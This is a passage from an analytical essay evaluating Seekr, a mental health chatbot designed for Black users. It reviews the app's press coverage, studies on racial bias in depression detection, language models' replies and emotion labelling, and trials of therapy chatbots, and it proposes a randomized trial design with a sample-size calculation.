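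The Drew students are the only organized group of users on record. One of them, Adrian Mendoza, said he was grateful for the chance to use Seekr "to find liberation and discover our authentic deep selves". Drew University's article doesn't report the class size, how often the students used their subscriptions or what the other students thought.

### What the coverage adds

Most coverage of Seekr consists of interviews with Butler and profiles from institutions that taught, employed or supported him. In their introductions, Griese, a 2023 podcast and the magazine Geez all call Seekr a "distinctly Black conversational artificial intelligence with mental health capacities", and Drew and the App Store listing use nearly the same words. The phrase evidently comes from Butler's biography.

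Griese's 2022 interview for AI and Faith is still the most informative account. In it, Butler said he thinks an app like Seekr helps by letting people move what is in their heads onto a screen, where it may look less loud and jumbled than it felt. Griese asked whether anyone else was doing similar work, and Butler answered that in some ways he was leading the field. She didn't ask him for evidence that Seekr works. The interview also publicized a panel on which Butler was about to speak for AI and Faith.

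Butler then appeared on two podcasts in 2023. In February, he talked for about an hour with Tasha Hunter, a mental health therapist, about Seekr, his introduction to Internal Family Systems and his hopes for what it could do for Black people, according to When We Speak's *60. Dr. Philip Butler*. Hunter is the only interviewer known to have clinical training, but her published summary praises the conversation and does not assess the app. The description of Butler's 40-minute appearance on Vox Humanities in July gives only his biography.

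In spring 2024, Simon mentioned Seekr in the introduction to the Geez interview, then moved on to other subjects. The interview has more about Butler's wider aim of getting Black people to make technology. Butler suggested that churches buy a few computers and have younger members teach older ones to use them, which would help with the lack of laptops more directly than a phone app can. That June, Butler discussed teaching on a podcast from the Wabash Center, which supports teachers of religion. The episode description in the center's *Artificial Intelligence, Theology and Teaching* (2024) doesn't mention Seekr.

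The most prominent recent coverage is a June 2026 episode of *Complexified*. Religion News Service introduced Butler's work as an alternative to AI that companies build for productivity and profit, and emphasized good questions over good answers. The episode is not fully independent coverage. According to Religion News Service's page for the show, it is a joint production with an institute at Iliff, Butler's employer, and the host, Amanda Henderson, directs that institute.

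None of these articles or episode descriptions reports a test of the app, includes an outside clinician's opinion of it, or quotes any of Seekr's dialogue. None raises the question of what Seekr does when a user is suicidal, though a reporter with an iPhone could have begun testing this by buying the app for $4.49.

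## How to judge whether a chatbot made for Black users helps them

Butler's case for Seekr combines three claims: general systems serve Black users poorly, a chatbot can deliver therapy that works, and cultural grounding makes the chatbot better for the people it is meant for. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. For example, a chatbot could correctly interpret what Black users tell it without easing their depression, or ease their depression with exercises that would have worked as well without the cultural grounding.

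### Signs of depression in Black users' writing

Some software looks for depression in what people write, but the University of Pennsylvania study *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt that it works for Black users. The study analyzed the Facebook posts of 868 Americans, half Black and half white. The two groups were similar in age and had a similar mix of men and women. All participants also filled in the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question depression questionnaire.

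Earlier research had linked depression to frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". That held for the white participants, but the Black participants' use of these words didn't vary with depression. Expressions of worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging also increased with depression only among the white participants.

The researchers then trained statistical models on one group's posts and tried to predict the depression scores of people whose posts were not used in training. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

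| Posts used for training | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The models accounted for at most about 15% of the variation in scores among white users, but under 2% among Black users regardless of which group's posts the researchers used for training. These shares come from squaring the correlations.

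Training on too few Black people, the usual explanation for a racial gap like this, can't easily account for what Rai and colleagues found. They used similar amounts of text from each group, and the model trained on Black users' posts still did better on white users than on other Black users. Collecting more data from Black people, the usual remedy, may not help much if their posts contain few signs of depression, or signs that these methods miss. A far larger collection might still do better, since the study had only 434 people in each group.

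The kind of data may matter more than the amount. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied that people who face prejudice have good reason not to disclose mental illness on Facebook, because it is public. He expects private conversations to reveal more signs of depression, and newer language models, trained on vastly more text, to detect more of them. Sharath Guntuku, the study's senior author, said in the Chicago Crusader's *Language of Depression Among Black Americans is Not the Same* that the cause of the study's result was unknown and could include differences in how people use social media or in the words they use for depression.

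The questionnaire is another possible cause. If the PHQ-9 measures depression less accurately in Black respondents, no model could predict their scores well, even from good text.

A scripted Seekr largely avoids the problem because it asks users how they feel. A generative version that tried to infer a user's mood from her messages would need testing on private conversations with Black users.

### How language models answer Black users

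*Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of GPT-4's replies to Reddit posts from people seeking help. Replies to posters the model classified as Black scored 2% to 13% lower on empathy than replies to posters whose race it couldn't infer. However, the scores barely changed when the researchers varied only the writer's apparent race and gender in otherwise identical posts, so some of the original gap may have come from what people wrote about. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

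Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the newest audit, *CompAIssionate Other*. They put a sentence such as "I'm Black" or "I'm White" in front of each of about 1,300 social media posts, most of them expressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and collected replies from six language models. The models recognized suicide risk and offered crisis resources at almost the same rate whether the writer named a marginalized identity or a majority one.

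The difference was in how the replies explained the distress. One writer had always supported everyone else and felt alone after a close friend died. When that writer was Black, the model attributed the loneliness partly to an expectation that Black people be strong or happy for others, though the post never mentioned one. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed distress to a marginalized identity in 4.6% of replies to one set of posts and 8.7% of replies to another, compared with 0.5% or less for majority identities. For writers who said they were Black, the highest rate in any model was 12%.

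These failures occurred in a minority of cases, and an explanation can be right even when the user didn't offer it. The test also covered only single replies, and another AI model did most of the grading. But the mistake is especially relevant to a culturally grounded chatbot, because its scriptwriter has good reason to include racism as an explanation. A grieving user may only want to talk about her friend. Seekr often asks questions, which is a good way to avoid this mistake as long as the questions don't assume the answer.

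Chatbots may be weaker at treatment advice than at handling crises. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) tested four models on ten psychiatric cases, each presented with no race, an implied race, or an explicit statement that the patient was African American. Two psychologists judged that the models often proposed worse treatment when the case implied or stated the patient's race, while the diagnoses changed little. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen in practice.

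In contrast, *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025), a study of AI replies about post-traumatic stress, found that non-white participants rated the models as slightly more empathetic than white participants did. Non-white participants gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 an average rating of 3.81, while white participants gave it 3.53. The differences could be due to chance, and the researchers combined all non-white participants into one group, so the study is only weak evidence against the idea that Black users will generally find a standard model cold.

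### Dialect and better data

A chatbot may also mistake dialect for anger. Some therapy chatbots use software that labels the emotions in a text. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared such software's labels with people's labels for 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American English, they relied only on Black annotators who speak it. Among tweets without anger, SpanEmo, a popular program, wrongly detected it in 60% of those in African American English and 25% of the others. The false anger rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was 2.8 times as high for tweets in African American English as for the others.

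The researchers also tested Latimer, a version of the same GPT model that its developers had tuned on folk tales, oral histories and community publications. Latimer still falsely detected anger 2.6 times as often in African American English as in other tweets. It missed joy 3.5 times as often, compared with four times for GPT-4o mini. Dorn and colleagues count this as progress, but a user would hardly notice the difference. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014 and only three annotators spoke the dialect, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Still, a chatbot that mistakes a joke for anger would be a poor companion for someone who already worries about seeming angry at work.

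Better data has a clearer use in speech recognition, where the problem is that programs get words wrong. The recordings that Howard University and Google collected come from 32 states. Howard says existing speech data contains little natural African American English, partly because Black users have learned to change how they talk to voice assistants. Howard first opened the collection only to researchers at historically Black institutions, which would have excluded Butler's institute, though Google may use it to improve its own products. These terms were still in place in fall 2025, according to Flannery in *AI and HU*.

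The recordings could help a future version of Seekr that accepts spoken input. They wouldn't improve typed conversations, and even with a perfect transcript, the chatbot would still have the problem that Rai and colleagues found in written text.

### Whether therapy chatbots relieve distress

Most of the evidence on therapy chatbots concerns cognitive behavioral therapy. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies and reports consistent short-term reductions in depression, with mixed results for anxiety. In the first randomized trial, college students who used the chatbot Woebot for two weeks improved more on depression than students who only received information. The difference was about 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate effect. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread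 around the average.)

Eight of the ten randomized trials in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* tested programs that select from prepared responses, and two tested generative ones, so the findings are more relevant to scripted chatbots. The treatments lasted between one and 16 weeks, and four of the trials followed participants for one to three months afterward, so the results don't show how a year of conversations with Seekr would affect a user.

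In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 160 adults to use either a scripted version of Woebot or a partly generative one for two weeks. The generative version summarized a user's problem in a way the user accepted 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted version. But satisfaction was about the same in both groups, and so was the sense of a bond with the chatbot.

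The trial is unusual because 47 of its participants, or 29%, were Black, about twice the Black share of the population. But 22 Black users in one group and 25 in the other are too few for a useful comparison, since groups of that size can reliably show only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The trial didn't aim to measure relief from depression or anxiety, and all of its authors worked for Woebot's maker.

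A larger trial shows why use is a poor measure of improvement. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, gave 540 American adults either a generative therapy app called Limbic Care or a digital workbook with the same exercises. Over six weeks, people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but depression and anxiety fell by similar amounts in both groups. The app's makers ran the trial, so the finding that it didn't reduce symptoms more than the workbook is more credible than a favorable result would have been. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement may have happened without treatment.

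Seekr's streaks and weekly graphs measure how much people use it. Limbic Care increased use without giving people any extra relief, so if Butler published figures showing that people talk to Seekr every night, they would be good evidence that people like it but only weak evidence that it works.

These trials also don't test Internal Family Systems (IFS), the less researched therapy that Seekr mainly uses. Good results from IFS with a therapist would only partly apply to Seekr, because a scripted app can't exercise a therapist's judgment. Research on IFS for post-traumatic stress, such as the work by Ally and colleagues, also addresses a more specific problem than Seekr, which offers everyday self-reflection. For now, Seekr's exercises may plausibly help some people, but Woebot's success is not a reason to assume that they do.

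### What cultural grounding adds

In Popowski and colleagues' study, 25 Black adults tried Small Steps, a general-purpose texting program. Fifteen said it should address the particular challenges that Black people face, eight wanted help finding Black therapists, and nine wanted to talk directly with other Black users.

The same study suggests that a tool can help people a lot without cultural grounding. Participants said the texts motivated them, calmed them and helped them question negative thoughts. Ten especially liked the stories from other people with mental health problems, although those stories weren't specifically about Black life. Some participants became more open to therapy or to confiding in others. But they had also spent weeks in an all-Black discussion group, which several described as a safe space. Because the study had no comparison group, the texts, the discussion group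 or the attention from researchers could each have caused the change.

If the group was responsible, Seekr may be missing something useful, because it offers a Black persona but no contact with Black people. Butler's plan to connect users with therapists, healers and doulas would come closer to what these participants asked for.

Cultural grounding can also exclude people. One multiracial participant had felt unwelcome in Black spaces before and asked that the program include people like her. A chatbot with a narrow idea of Black life could make some Black users feel unwelcome too.

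Other designers have made different choices. Arki based Eri on an adapted form of cognitive behavioral therapy, which researchers have at least tested in chatbots. Howard's Kamilah 2.0 converses much as Seekr does. Woodson told The Dig that "the AI doesn't tell users who they are" but prompts them to explore the question themselves. Her app also includes mood tracking, and a designated person at the counseling center can see data from the app on a dashboard. This gives students less privacy, but it would let a university check whether users improve and whether they later see a counselor. The Dig reports no results. Neither design is evidence that cultural grounding works, though Howard is probably in the best position to find out.

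### The case for a general model

A skeptic could argue that a capable general model with good instructions would make a special chatbot unnecessary. The audit by Goel and colleagues supports this view, because the researchers improved the models' replies by changing the instructions, without collecting new data or building a new model. When they replaced a simple request to be helpful and empathetic with a protocol written in consultation with a clinician, the rate at which the six models blamed distress on marginalized identities fell from 1.9% to 0.3% on one set of posts and from 3.6% to 0.8% on the other. With the protocol, the models also offered crisis resources in 93% to 100% of replies.

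A general model can also respond to situations that a scriptwriter didn't foresee, and many people already have access to one at no extra cost.

However, the instructions also made the models less likely to engage with identity at all. A Black user who wants to talk about a racist manager might get a careful answer that never quite addresses racism. This is close to the dismissal that participants in Popowski and colleagues' study feared from non-Black listeners. Better instructions might fix this too, but to find out, the researchers would have to ask Black users whether the replies felt right, and this audit didn't involve any.

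Some of Butler's reasons for building Seekr would still hold even if a general model worked equally well. He wants Black people to make technology and own their data, and neither aim depends on symptom scores. But someone choosing an app to feel better needs to know how it compares with the best alternative available now, rather than with a poorly instructed chatbot from 2022.

### A trial for Seekr

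A fair test would randomly divide Black adults with symptoms of depression into three groups. One would use Seekr, another would use the same chatbot without its cultural content, and the third would join a waiting list and get Seekr after the test. Comparing the Seekr group with the waiting list would show whether the app helps, and comparing it with the group using the other chatbot would show whether the cultural content contributes to that benefit.

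The plain version would be the hardest part to make. It should keep Seekr's IFS exercises, length, reminders and badges, and remove only the Black persona, the cadence and the references to Black life. If it were dull, Seekr would do better for a reason unrelated to its cultural grounding. A standard voice is the right comparison because most alternatives use one, though Butler could reasonably object that it isn't neutral. Researchers would also have to decide whether to tell both groups that a Black man created the app, because knowing that might build trust.

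The main outcome should be depression after eight weeks, measured again a few months later. Because everyone in the trial is Black, a questionnaire that scores all Black people slightly too high or too low would affect the groups equally. A questionnaire that doesn't cover how some Black people experience depression would be a bigger problem, because it could fail to detect a real improvement. The researchers should choose a questionnaire already validated with Black adults and check its results against interviews by clinicians who don't know which group each person is in.

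The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose they choose 0.3 standard deviations. Scores on the PHQ-9 run from 0 to 27, and the standard deviation among Popowski and colleagues' participants was 5.7, so this would be a difference of about 1.7 points. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of finding one that does. Those choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

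people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175

Three groups would need about 525 people. If 30% did not complete the final questionnaire, the researchers would have to recruit 750, or 250 per group. They should ask people who stop using the app to complete the questionnaire anyway, since leaving them out would make Seekr look better than it is.

The difference between the two chatbots may well be smaller than the difference between Seekr and no app. Detecting a difference half as large, 0.15 standard deviations, would take four times as many people, or about 700 per group. A trial with 175 per group could therefore show that Seekr works but leave the value of its cultural content uncertain. Adding a fourth group that uses a well-instructed general model would test the skeptic's argument, but it would require another 175 people before allowing for dropouts.

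Cultural grounding might also make more people willing to try a chatbot, which this trial wouldn't measure because its volunteers have already agreed to try one. Willingness matters because Butler wants to reach people who aren't interested in therapy. Even if Seekr helped each user no more than the plain version, it could do more good if more people started using it. Researchers could test this cheaply by randomly showing people an invitation to one version or the other and counting how many accept.

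Finally, the researchers need to record harms in every group, including suicidal crises, marked increases in depression, distress after an exercise and decisions to put off therapy because the app seemed sufficient. Everyone should have a crisis number, and a clinician should be available to respond. Campellone and colleagues and Popowski and colleagues both excluded people with a current plan and intent to end their lives, which was sensible but means their studies provide little evidence about the users at greatest risk. Even if none of 175 Seekr users came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1.7%, so the developer would have to keep monitoring for rare harms after the trial ended.
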